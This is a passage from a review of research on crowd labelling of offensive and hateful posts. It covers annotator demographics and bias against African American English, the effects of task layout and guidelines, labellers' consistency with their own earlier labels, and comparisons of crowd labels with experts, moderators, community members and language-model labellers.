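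Of 1,950 pairs of worker and target traits, 900 (46%) showed a significant difference. This count is probably too high, because the significance test treats each label as independent even though the average worker gave about 17 labels. In a small group, one strict worker's labels can make the whole group look strict.

Giorgi and colleagues then had a language model called Solar label the same posts while playing each worker, based on traits given in the prompt. Only 65 pairs (3%) showed a significant difference. In the 36 pairs where both people and the model showed one, the intensities were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.11). The model labelled most posts the same way whichever worker it was playing. Individual quirks can make a small group of people look biased, and the model had no such quirks, so part of the gap between the 900 pairs for people and the 65 for the model may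 be an artefact of the test. Three other small language models also failed to reproduce the human pattern, though all four are far weaker than current models.

An earlier study, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), compared ratings of the same 25,500 news comments from three separate groups: African American workers, LGBTQ workers and a control group who were neither. Each group gave every comment five ratings. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group, so if the control group called 10% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ group would call about 10.4% toxic. The difference between the control group and the African American group was smaller and not significant. The largest gap was for threats, where the control group's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American group, but threats were rare.

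These averages hide disagreements that cancel out. On a four-point scale, the African American group's mean toxicity rating differed from the control group's by at least one point for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ group's did for 12.5%. About 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups' means were equal. A rater's identity therefore seems to matter most for comments about identity, where it can raise or lower ratings. However, any two sets of five people will sometimes disagree by a point, and the near-identical figures for two such different groups suggest that much of the 12% is ordinary disagreement.

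Recruitment may have made the groups more alike. A contractor chose workers aged 18 to 35 with the highest scores on a test of 50 labelling questions. Goyal and colleagues drew their 382,500 ratings from only hundreds of workers, so the average worker gave at least several hundred ratings. Their statistical model did not include a separate baseline for each worker. Odds as close to even as 0.957 may therefore reflect a few unusual workers, even though they were statistically significant.

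In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults to rate the warmth and competence of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and women. The participants also labelled seven posts about each group, all of them posts on which expert labellers had already disagreed. Each additional point of competence on an eight-point scale went with 3% more hate speech labels on posts about that group, which would mean about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. Warmth had no significant effect. If low competence ratings reflect prejudice, the competence result fits the finding that workers with racist beliefs were more lenient towards anti-Black posts.

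### Two conclusions from the POPQUORN data

The main issue in a disagreement over the POPQUORN dataset is whether several labels from one worker count as several pieces of evidence. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 people through Prolific to match the US population by sex, age and race. These workers rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), giving 13,036 ratings, or about 50 per worker.

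Pei and Jurgens concluded that people's backgrounds affect how offensive they rate comments. Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white participants, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men and women did not differ significantly. The model included race, age, gender and education together, so each estimated difference accounts for the other three. It also included a separate baseline for each comment, because some comments are more offensive than others.

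The original analysis did not give each worker a baseline, so a strict worker aged 62 who gives 50 high ratings counts as 50 separate pieces of evidence that people in their sixties are strict. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran the analysis with and without a baseline for each worker. The table shows selected results in rating points. An estimate usually counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

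| Group and comparison | Estimate, without → with worker baselines | Standard error, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with Asian | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.04 → 0.16 |
| Hispanic, compared with Asian | −0.41 → −0.40 | 0.08 → 0.28 |
| Non-binary, compared with men | −0.23 → −0.23 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Aged 25–29, compared with over 65 | −0.30 → −0.30 | 0.04 → 0.16 |

The estimates hardly change, but the standard errors become about 3.5 times as large and no effect remains significant. The first model describes how these 262 people rated the comments. The number of people matters much more than the number of ratings for learning whether other Black or older workers would rate them the same way.

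Background may still have an effect, even though the result is no longer statistically significant. With worker baselines, the 95% interval for the difference between Black and Asian workers runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so there could be no difference or a difference of half a point. A study with a similar mix of people would need about 1,500 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19.

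In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues tested 455 possible effects, covering worker traits, 113 features of the comments' wording, and combinations of the two. Their model pulls weak or uncertain effects towards zero, and they kept the seven whose 90% intervals excluded zero. Five were features of wording, such as the number of hateful words, and none was a worker trait on its own. This count does not show that wording explains most of the variation. Wording features also had more chances to be kept, because there were far more of them than worker traits.

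The other two surviving effects depend on both a worker's trait and a comment's wording. For example, hateful words raised older workers' ratings more than younger workers' ratings, whereas a general age effect would have raised older workers' ratings on all comments.

Maurer and colleagues also analysed part of the corpus that Giorgi and colleagues used, with 1,385 workers. Again, no worker trait predicted ratings on its own, but the combination of age and politics did. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An average over all older workers would combine these opposite patterns. The analysis did not include the target's identity, so it does not directly test the 900 pairs.

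Beliefs predicted labels better in an international dataset of 4,309 workers. Maurer and colleagues split the workers in half and analysed each half separately. The only trait that independently predicted labels in both halves was how much importance workers placed on protecting vulnerable people from harm.

### Why a group average says little about one worker

With 50 ratings per worker, the roughly 3.5-fold increase in POPQUORN's standard errors implies that about a quarter of the variation in ratings of the same comment comes from some workers being consistently stricter than others. Demographics explain little of this difference between workers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single demographic trait explained more than 2.6% of the variation in labels for the same POPQUORN comment. The highest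 figure in any of their three datasets was 6.2%.

They divide a worker's label into three parts:

label = average for the post + shift for the worker's group + individual remainder

The remainder includes personal taste, mood and mistakes. Averaging over n workers from the same group divides the remainder's variance by n but doesn't change the size of the group's shift. A small shift can therefore be clear in a large group's average but almost useless for predicting one person's label.

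Suppose workers fall into two equally large groups, half of all workers flag a certain post, and group membership explains 2.6% of the variation in their labels. About 58% of one group would flag the post, compared with about 42% of the other. With 100 workers from each group, this gap would usually be noticeable. But guessing one worker's label from their group would be right only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

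The same happens in real data. Wang and colleagues found that two workers from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. They also gave language models each worker's demographic profile. With prompting alone, this barely changed the models' accuracy on individual labels (from 58.7% to 58.9% at best), but it reduced the squared error by about a third when the models predicted the average label from all the workers who labelled a post.

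A platform that chose workers by age, race or gender would therefore learn very little about any one worker's bias. The stronger belief scales predict bias better, but even racist beliefs explain only about a quarter of the variance in ratings of anti-Black posts.

### Three reasons for flagging a harmless AAE post

A worker may flag a harmless AAE post because they don't know the dialect, are prejudiced against Black people, or have a low threshold for offence. All three lead to the same label on that post, but they should affect the worker's labels on other posts differently. The table shows the expected effect of each cause on its own.

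| Reason | Harmless AAE posts | Anti-Black posts in standard English | Swearing in standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the dialect | More flags | No change | No change |
| Prejudice against Black people | More flags | Fewer flags | No change |
| Low threshold for offence | More flags | More flags | More flags |

The data from Sap and colleagues are the most useful because they cover all three kinds of post. Workers with racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and, in the second study, tended to rate AAE posts as more offensive. In the first study, these beliefs had no significant link with ratings of ordinary swearing. This is the pattern expected from prejudice, but while the evidence is strong for anti-Black posts, it is weak for AAE posts, where the effects were small or only nearly significant.

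Workers' support for free speech may reflect a high threshold for calling language offensive, or it may reflect prejudice, and the two can be hard to separate. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes an experiment by Roussos and Dovidio in which people with more anti-Black prejudice tended to defend hate speech against Black people as free speech. Someone with a consistently high threshold would defend hate speech whatever the target's race. Researchers who ask only about free speech could therefore mistake some prejudice for a principled belief in free speech.

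Workers' thresholds for offensiveness differ, as the worker term in Kennedy and colleagues' model shows, but they also depend on the kind of offence. Workers with traditional values were stricter about swearing and more lenient about anti-Black posts, so no single threshold describes them. Strictness about swearing can become labelling bias if one group's harmless posts contain more swear words. The AAE posts in the second study could include swearing, and workers with traditional values rated them as more offensive. But traditional values and racist beliefs were correlated (0.41), and Sap and colleagues did not test them together, so this result could reflect either.

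None of the surveys tested whether workers understood AAE. Workers' race is a poor guide to whether they know the dialect, so the similar ratings from Black and white workers do not rule out misunderstanding. A better survey would ask workers what a sentence such as "I saw his ass yesterday" means before asking whether it is offensive. Researchers can also tell workers which dialect they are reading, as Sap, Card and colleagues did in 2019, and measure whether they flag fewer posts.

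## What experiments show about instructions and task design

Experiments can give comparable groups of workers different versions of a task. If the labels then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference between the versions is the cause. Small differences, such as a line of text above the tweet, have shifted the share of posts that workers flag by around 10 percentage points. Workers also often change their answer when they see the same post twice, which limits how much of the variation in labels any belief or background could explain.

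### Telling workers a tweet's dialect

In a 2019 study, Sap and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label 1,351 tweets from the Davidson data and another Twitter dataset. A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. A second group of 143 also saw the dialect that Blodgett and colleagues' model predicted. A third group of 81 saw the tweet with a line describing its author as, for example, "likely Black/African American", based on the same prediction. Five workers in each group labelled each tweet, saying whether it seemed offensive to them and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. The table shows their answers for AAE tweets, as percentages.

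| | Tweet only | Dialect notice | Race notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone: yes | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Offensive to anyone: maybe | 25.1 | 22.7 | 28.4 |
| Offensive to you: yes | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Offensive to you: maybe | 12.5 | 12.8 | 15.0 |

Workers were 9 points less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive to anyone if they saw a notice about dialect, and 12 points less likely if they saw one about race. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only the race notice had a statistically significant effect. The choice of question had a larger effect than either notice. Without a notice, workers were 16 points more likely to say the tweet was offensive to anyone than to say it offended them.

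The effect is probably too large to come from a few unusually strict workers in the control group. If yes counts as 1 and maybe as 0.5, the average answer about "anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either notice. If consistent differences between workers accounted for a quarter of the variance, roughly as in the POPQUORN data, that drop would still be about 3.5 to 4 times its standard error. The true ratio may be lower, because workers could label as many tweets as they liked and a few may have supplied many of the labels.

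It is less clear why the notices worked. They came with instructions explaining that the reclaimed n-word and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE. Workers may have learned what the words mean, or they may have followed the hint. Sap and colleagues also point out that people may not want to seem prejudiced.

The sample covered every toxicity category, so some of the AAE tweets presumably contained real insults, and the published results combine these with the harmless ones. Workers who saw a notice may have flagged fewer real insults as well as fewer harmless tweets, so the results don't show how far the false positive rate fell.

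### Splitting the questions across screens

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, changed only the layout of the task. They randomly assigned 917 Prolific workers in the United States to one of five layouts. All workers saw the same definitions and labelled up to 50 tweets from the same set of 3,000 Davidson tweets, saying whether each contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Three workers labelled each tweet in each layout. The table gives the percentage of labels that were positive.

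| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

Workers flagged the least offensive language when both questions were on the same screen. They may have felt that ticking one box was enough, whereas with separate screens they had to answer each question. Workers who went through the whole batch twice flagged less of whatever they looked for on the second pass, and Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue.

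Some of these differences are due to chance, because each layout had only about 183 workers and some groups will have included more strict workers than others. If a quarter of the variation in labels for the same tweet came from consistent strictness, the highest and lowest of five identical layouts would typically differ by about 3 to 4 points. The observed differences were 7.4 points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech, so layout probably does matter. But the order of the two screens changed hate speech labels by only 1.4 points. Kern and colleagues report this effect as statistically significant, but it is only about twice its standard error even if every label is treated as independent.

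The direction of a layout effect is also hard to predict. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues cite, workers flagged more offensive language when both questions were on one screen (40%) than when they were split across two (34% to 35%).

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, on each layout's labels and tested the resulting classifiers on labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive and on non-offensive labels) ranged from 77% for the single-screen layout to 80%. The classifiers did no better on labels from their own layout than on the rest, unlike the classifiers that Wich and colleagues trained on strict and lenient workers. But the single-screen classifier agreed less with the other four (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than they did with one another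 (0.86 to 0.90).

Fatigue cannot fully explain layout effects, because language models show them too. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The share of tweets the models flagged as offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across the six designs that did not ask for a confidence score, compared with 3.3 points across the five layouts for people. However, asking both questions together lowered the share workers flagged as offensive by 6 points and raised the models' share by about 3. Dataset builders therefore can't rely on a language model to pretest a layout meant for people.

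### Asking workers to apply a rule or give an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive instructions, which tell workers to apply one rule even if they disagree with it, from descriptive instructions, which ask for their own view. A social media company training a classifier to enforce its policy would want prescriptive instructions, while a researcher studying how opinions differ would want descriptive ones. Many datasets were labelled under instructions that are not clearly either kind.

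Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Davidson tweets as hateful or not. Kappa measures agreement on the same scale as alpha.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None beyond a short prompt | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
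| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition did not help. Röttger and colleagues conclude that workers with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when they are asked about criteria. This matters because many existing datasets were labelled by workers who were given little more than a definition.

The guidelines seem to have changed which tweets workers flagged much more than how many. The share of labels in the smaller category can be calculated from agreement and kappa. It was about 20% in the two groups without guidelines and 17% in the group with them. If "hateful" was the smaller category, all three groups used that label about equally often.

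One set of guidelines and 200 tweets cannot show how large the gain would be elsewhere, but other work also suggests a gain. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) had 400 Davidson tweets relabelled and found that labellers agreed more when given explicit criteria. *HateDay* (2024), a multilingual dataset of tweets, gave labellers extensive guidelines and had them practise on rounds of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7. That figure may slightly overstate their agreement, because training also ended if a round reached 0.7 by chance.

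Discussion between labellers may help too. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of people who knew Myanmar's politics labelled the same posts and gave each other feedback. Their agreement rose from 69% to 93% over four rounds, though practice could explain part of the gain.

The evidence on incentives is less direct. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested check questions with known answers on Prolific workers who were choosing between chatbot responses. The results suggest that well-chosen questions can identify careful workers. But each worker had only seven other tasks, so one mistake changed their accuracy by 14 percentage points. Check questions are also harder to write for offensive posts, because people often disagree about the right answer.

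Task design can also make workers disagree more. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 60 workers talked to a chatbot about their own experience of immigration, religion or gender before labelling 30 posts. They could consult the chatbot's summary of the conversation while they worked. A control group of 44 labelled the same posts without the conversation.

Workers who had the conversation called posts "clearly harmful" 17.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% in the control group. They also gave 25 of the 30 posts a higher average harm rating than the control group did, but they agreed with each other less (an alpha of 0.07, compared with 0.11). On posts about gender, the average rating hardly changed but the ratings varied more, so some workers must have become stricter and others more lenient.

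Munir and colleagues also recruited some workers with relevant personal experience, such as being migrants, and others without it, but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly. Munir and colleagues argue that experience affects labels mainly when the task brings it to mind, which could be one reason surveys find weak links between background and labels. The study is small, though. Its posts were also written to be ambiguous, so the effect on ordinary posts is probably smaller. Workers may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm.

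### Workers who label the same post twice

If workers' labels reflected only their fixed traits and the post, a worker would give the same post the same label every time. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = difficulty of the post + stable tendency of the worker + situational noise

Situational noise comes from things that change from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness or distraction. To separate it from a worker's stable way of reading a post, researchers have to ask the worker to label the same post more than once, which they seldom do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 language-processing papers and found only 56 relevant publications that reported how often workers agreed with their own earlier labels.

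Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked bilingual Prolific workers to label 96 texts as hateful or not, and again at least two weeks later. Half the texts appeared in English and half in German, and half switched language between rounds. The analysis covers the 22 workers who finished both rounds and passed every attention check.

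On average, these workers repeated their answers 74.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.49). Switching language did not lower the figure. The most consistent worker repeated 91.6% of their answers and the least consistent 20%. Someone choosing at random between two options would repeat about half, so the 20% looks more like a misread button or a recording error than carelessness. Without that worker, the average would be about 77%.

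*Consistency is Key* found almost the same self-agreement, 74.4%, when 16 workers relabelled 50 tweets for offensiveness after two weeks. Earlier workers had disagreed about these tweets, which came from Leonardelli and colleagues' data, so self-agreement would probably be higher on ordinary tweets.

Self-agreement limits what stable traits can explain. Two workers can disagree about a post because they consistently read it differently or because of situational noise. A worker's disagreement with their own earlier label can come only from the noise, provided that their views haven't changed. This gives:

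share of disagreement due to stable differences = 1 − (disagreement with own earlier label ÷ disagreement with other workers)

In the bilingual study, workers disagreed with themselves on 25.5% of texts and with one another on 35.8%, so stable differences between workers account for about 29% of the disagreement. For the 50 disputed tweets, the figures are 25.6% and 31.7%, which gives 19%. Both estimates are rough because the groups were small. They cover all stable differences, including politics, prejudice, knowledge of a dialect and personal taste, so no survey of workers' traits could explain a larger share of the disagreement in the same task.

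Predictions of a single label have a similar accuracy limit. Suppose a worker has an 85% chance of flagging a certain post each time they see it. The chance that they give the same answer twice is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. Someone who knew everything stable about that worker would predict a flag and be right 85% of the time. If workers were instead certain about some posts and tossed a coin on others, the same rate of repeat agreement would lower the limit to 74.5%.

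These limits apply to single labels. Noise averages out over many posts, so a trait can still predict a worker's average strictness well, or their bias score if they have labelled enough posts. Noise also partly averages out over workers. The majority label of the 22 bilingual workers stayed the same for 88.4% of texts, although most datasets have far fewer workers per post.

### Which part of the spread a dataset builder can change

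Situational noise depends partly on the instructions workers get. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, workers with detailed guidelines disagreed with one another on 6.3% of labels, compared with 27.5% for workers with a short definition. Whatever makes one worker inconsistent also makes two workers disagree, and two workers can disagree for other reasons too, so the workers with guidelines must also have been consistent with themselves, at least over a short period. The guidelines therefore reduced both the noise and the stable differences between workers, removing about three quarters of the disagreement. A builder who wants workers to apply one rule can probably get most of this reduction by writing that rule out in detail.

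Less spread between workers does not necessarily mean less labelling bias. If the guidelines count every use of the n-word as hateful, workers will almost unanimously label harmless AAE posts containing it as hateful. Their bias scores will then be closer together but higher on average. Kern et al. and Röttger et al. report results for all tweets together, so it remains unclear whether layouts or guidelines change workers' bias against AAE.

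The dialect notice provides better evidence on that point, since workers who saw it flagged fewer tweets in African American English (AAE). A builder could add the notice's explanation of AAE words to the guidelines, then measure separately how often workers flag harmless and insulting AAE posts. Workers who still over-flag the harmless posts after reading the explanation are more likely to have a stable bias, which the builder can deal with only by replacing them or giving their labels less weight.

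## Crowd labels compared with those of experts, targeted communities and language models

Replacing a biased worker helps only if the reference label is right. The same workers can get very different scores when the reference label comes from experts, newspaper moderators or members of a targeted group rather than from other workers.

### Experts and moderators

*On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance* (Lopez Long, O'Neil and Kübler, 2021) relabelled the 3,456 comments that workers had collectively marked as abusive in two samples from a Jigsaw dataset of online comments. It rejected 54% of those labels, which cut the share of comments labelled abusive from 9.2% to 4.1% in one sample and from 8.1% to 3.8% in the other.

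Of the abuse labels from these workers that the experts rejected, about 81% were on comments that argued or criticised without insulting anyone, and 15% were on comments that discussed abuse. Only about 2% were on comments with colloquial swearing, like one of the comments that prompted the study, which praised a ramen restaurant and added that Portland "does kick a little ass".

The workers' combined labels match the experts' on 95.3% of all comments, counting every unchecked comment as a match. This figure hides most of the disagreement, because marking every comment as non-abusive would match on 96%. The study can't show how much abuse the workers missed, because the experts rechecked only comments that workers had flagged. Each sample had one main relabeller, so it is unclear how often two experts would have agreed.

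An earlier study by Waseem (2016), which Lopez Long and colleagues cite, also found that amateurs labelled more posts as hate speech than experts did. Waseem got better classifiers from expert labels, but when Lopez Long and colleagues used expert labels, their classifier's F1 on abusive comments fell from 29 to 10 in one sample and from 34 to 20 in the other. The lower scores don't mean the expert labels were worse, because those labels left fewer abusive comments to learn from and required the classifier to distinguish insults from complaints about insults.

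Crowd labels can also be compared with the decisions of professional moderators. Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues (2021), in *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, collected 85,000 comments from a German newspaper's website, including 7,141 that its moderators had blocked. For each comment, five crowd workers then judged whether it was fit to publish. The table shows how often the moderators had blocked the comments that workers rejected.

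| Workers who rejected the comment | Comments | Also blocked by moderators |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 28,833 | 16% |
| At least two | 11,193 | 25% |
| At least three (majority) | 4,516 | 34% |
| At least four | 1,628 | 42% |
| All five | 419 | 50% |

Assenmacher and colleagues describe the workers as stricter than the moderators. This is true of the average worker, who rejected 11% of comments compared with the moderators' 8.4%, but not of the workers' majority vote, which rejected only 5.3%. Workers often objected to different comments (an alpha of 0.19), so many objections never reached a majority.

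The workers' majority vote matches the moderators' decisions about 90% of the time, slightly less than the 92% that approving every comment would achieve. It catches only 21% of the comments the moderators blocked, and no worker objected to 35% of those blocked comments. Some of the mismatch probably arises because the moderators knew more than the workers, who judged each comment alone. For example, moderators could recognise troublesome accounts.

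Here too, classifiers learned the workers' labels more easily. The best classifier scored 0.91 on the workers' majority labels and 0.79 on moderators' decisions, where 1 means ranking every rejected comment above every accepted one and 0.5 is chance. Assenmacher and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that the moderators were wrong. A majority of five is less noisy than a single moderator's decision, and comments that three workers reject may be more obvious cases.

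Experts and workers can agree well when they answer the same narrow questions. In the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, one question asked workers whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and another asked whether it portrayed them negatively. An expert who answered the same questions about 120 comments matched the workers' majority vote on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the workers were unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers (a kappa of 0.65) more than the workers agreed with one another (0.47). In an early pilot that asked for one overall judgement, the kappa among workers was only 0.18.

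### People whom the slurs target

Expert labellers may not know how a particular community talks. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. They recruited 21 people through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, three networks for people working in AI. Each person labelled 100 posts containing one slur used against their own group. The slur was the n-word for six people, a homophobic slur for another six, and "bitch" for the other nine.

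They said whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. They also said whether the slur was derogatory and whether the author was reclaiming it.

Members of the same group had low agreement on whether to report a post, as measured by alpha. When they imagined an author from their group, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. When they imagined an outsider, it was about 0.25 for the homophobic slur and "bitch", but −0.06 for the n-word. Members may still have broadly agreed in that case, because alpha corrects for chance agreement, which is high when one answer dominates. If labellers each chose at random to report 90% of posts, any two would agree 82% of the time, but alpha would be about zero.

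Chance and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects how communities negotiate meaning rather than labelling error. Their interviews partly support this. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the homophobic slur because they saw it as belonging more to gay men. But other disagreements came from missing knowledge. Two people read a post about a "lemonade moment" differently because only one connected it with the singer Beyoncé. No one labelled the same post twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual people labelling inconsistently.

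The researchers also compared the labellers' answers with scores from Perspective API, a Google tool that rates text for toxicity. For posts containing the n-word, they compared the tool's score for attacks on identity with the share of labellers who would report the post. The two differed by 0.42 on average when labellers imagined a Black author and by 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. With six labellers, chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.14.

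Perspective gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40. One of these posts merely expressed amazement that somebody had "DOUBLED DOWN". Its score was 0.73 higher than the share of labellers who would report it, so at most one of the six would have done so. The tool made a similar mistake with a post about smoking 20 cigarettes that used the British slang word for them.

These failures can't all be corrected from the text alone, because the labellers' own answers changed with the author they imagined. The study shows that community members disagree, but not whether they label better than ordinary workers, because no outsiders labelled the same posts.

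### Language models as labellers

Labelling a whole dataset with one language model removes the differences between workers, but that model's tendencies then affect every label. Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 the same two questions about TikTok comments that workers had answered. They then trained classifiers on the labels from each source and tested the classifiers against the workers' majority votes.

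When each source supplied 3,800 labels, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on workers' labels in three of four comparisons, and better in the fourth. GPT-5.2's larger advantage was cost, as it labelled the full pool of about 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 labels from workers cost $316. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for nearly the whole pool beat those trained on workers' labels in three of four comparisons, by 2 to 5 points of F1 averaged over the two classes.

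The models still had biases by subject. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 marked 49 percentage points more as hostile than the workers did, and Qwen3.5 marked 55 points more. On comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2 was within a point of the workers, while Qwen3.5 flagged 16 points more. Choosing a model can therefore affect the labels for one subject much as choosing a strict worker does. The wording of the questions also matters. GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of the welfare comments when it had to make a single overall judgement, compared with 34% when it answered two questions.

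Classifiers trained on the models' labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more than 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on workers' labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to a person would therefore miss more errors if its classifier were trained on the models' labels.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a model can replace a human labeller. For each item in a random sample, the test draws three human labels, replaces one with the model's label and measures how agreement changes. It repeats this many times. The model passes if the results rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%.

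Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model could handle every type of data. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each used its best prompt. None passed on Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech corpus. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test drew labels from everyone. Only one, Gemma-3-12B, also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx labellers, so an overall pass can hide a poor match with one group. However, human agreement on that dataset was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test.

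Passing the test would not show that a model labels AAE fairly. If two workers and a model mislabel an AAE post in the same way, all three agree. A model that labelled the post correctly would lower the agreement and might fail. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that models share with people.

Neither study tested models on AAE posts, so it is unclear whether current models share workers' bias against them. The models' labels vary less than workers' labels, but they do not always centre on the typical worker's judgement. All nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol placed on Kennedy and colleagues' scale flagged posts more readily than the median worker. Asking one model to play many workers may not restore the variety, and Giorgi and colleagues found that it did not with small models.

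### The case that dissent is mostly error

A platform has to publish a post or remove it, and an ordinary classifier learns from one label per post. For these purposes, as Omar and colleagues argue, the signal that labellers share is what matters, and differences between individuals make it harder to find.

Much of the disagreement also looks accidental. Workers' own inconsistency accounted for 71% to 81% of it in the two repeat-labelling studies, and detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of it in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Labels would be more stable if workers disagreed mostly because of settled convictions, although workers following guidelines may be setting their convictions aside.

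Some labels are also hard to defend as differences of opinion. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a check of HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. A classifier disagreed with the reference label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these and judged 335 of the labels problematic (17% of the test posts), including "normal" labels on posts that used derogatory language about an identity group. They reviewed only the posts where the classifier disagreed with the label, and their count includes cases where the boundary between offensive and hateful was inconsistent.

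### The case that dissent is often a legitimate view

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and argue that researchers too often mistake differences of view for noise. They mainly criticise the "noisy sensor" fallacy, their term for treating each worker as an instrument that takes imperfect readings of one true value. Many methods for combining labels do this, so they give less weight to workers who disagree with the majority even when a post has no single true value. A minority who read a word differently will then lose influence, however carefully they label.

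High agreement among workers doesn't show that their labels are accurate, because a dataset builder can produce it by removing workers who disagree, and workers can produce it by guessing what the client wants so that they get paid. Some workers whom Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed described doing something similar. Munir, Mah and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of toxicity decisions. On a large platform, that would be a great many posts.

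Extra labels don't always produce consensus. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more ratings. Specialists disagree too. For *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three researchers relabelled hate speech using a United Nations definition. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.52, compared with 0.68 and 0.71 on two other tasks.

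Which labels people disagree over is weaker evidence of why they disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain was between "hate speech" and "offensive", and treats this as a dispute over values. But three classes form three possible pairs, so an even split would put a third of the disagreement there. Random mistakes would also cluster between neighbouring classes. Classifiers were over 22 points less accurate on disputed posts, but values, ambiguity or carelessness could each explain that.

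The two sides disagree partly because they count ambiguous posts differently. A worker who cannot tell whether a remark is sarcastic may label it differently on two days, each time for a sensible reason. Repeated labelling counts this as inconsistency. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason, so neither label would count as an error, even though the worker is not defending a view. This difference may help explain the gap between the 71% to 81% from repeated labelling and a finding the paper cites, that fewer than 25% of disagreements over chatbot responses were purely errors.

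### How the best-informed worker can score worst

Suppose a builder takes the reference labels from a majority of workers who don't know AAE. The invented example below has 20 posts, and the upper rows show how many of them each worker marks as offensive. In the last row, the reference labels come instead from a panel of AAE speakers, who mark none of the eight harmless AAE posts as offensive.

| | Posts | Typical outsider | AAE speaker | Careless worker |
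|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless AAE posts | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
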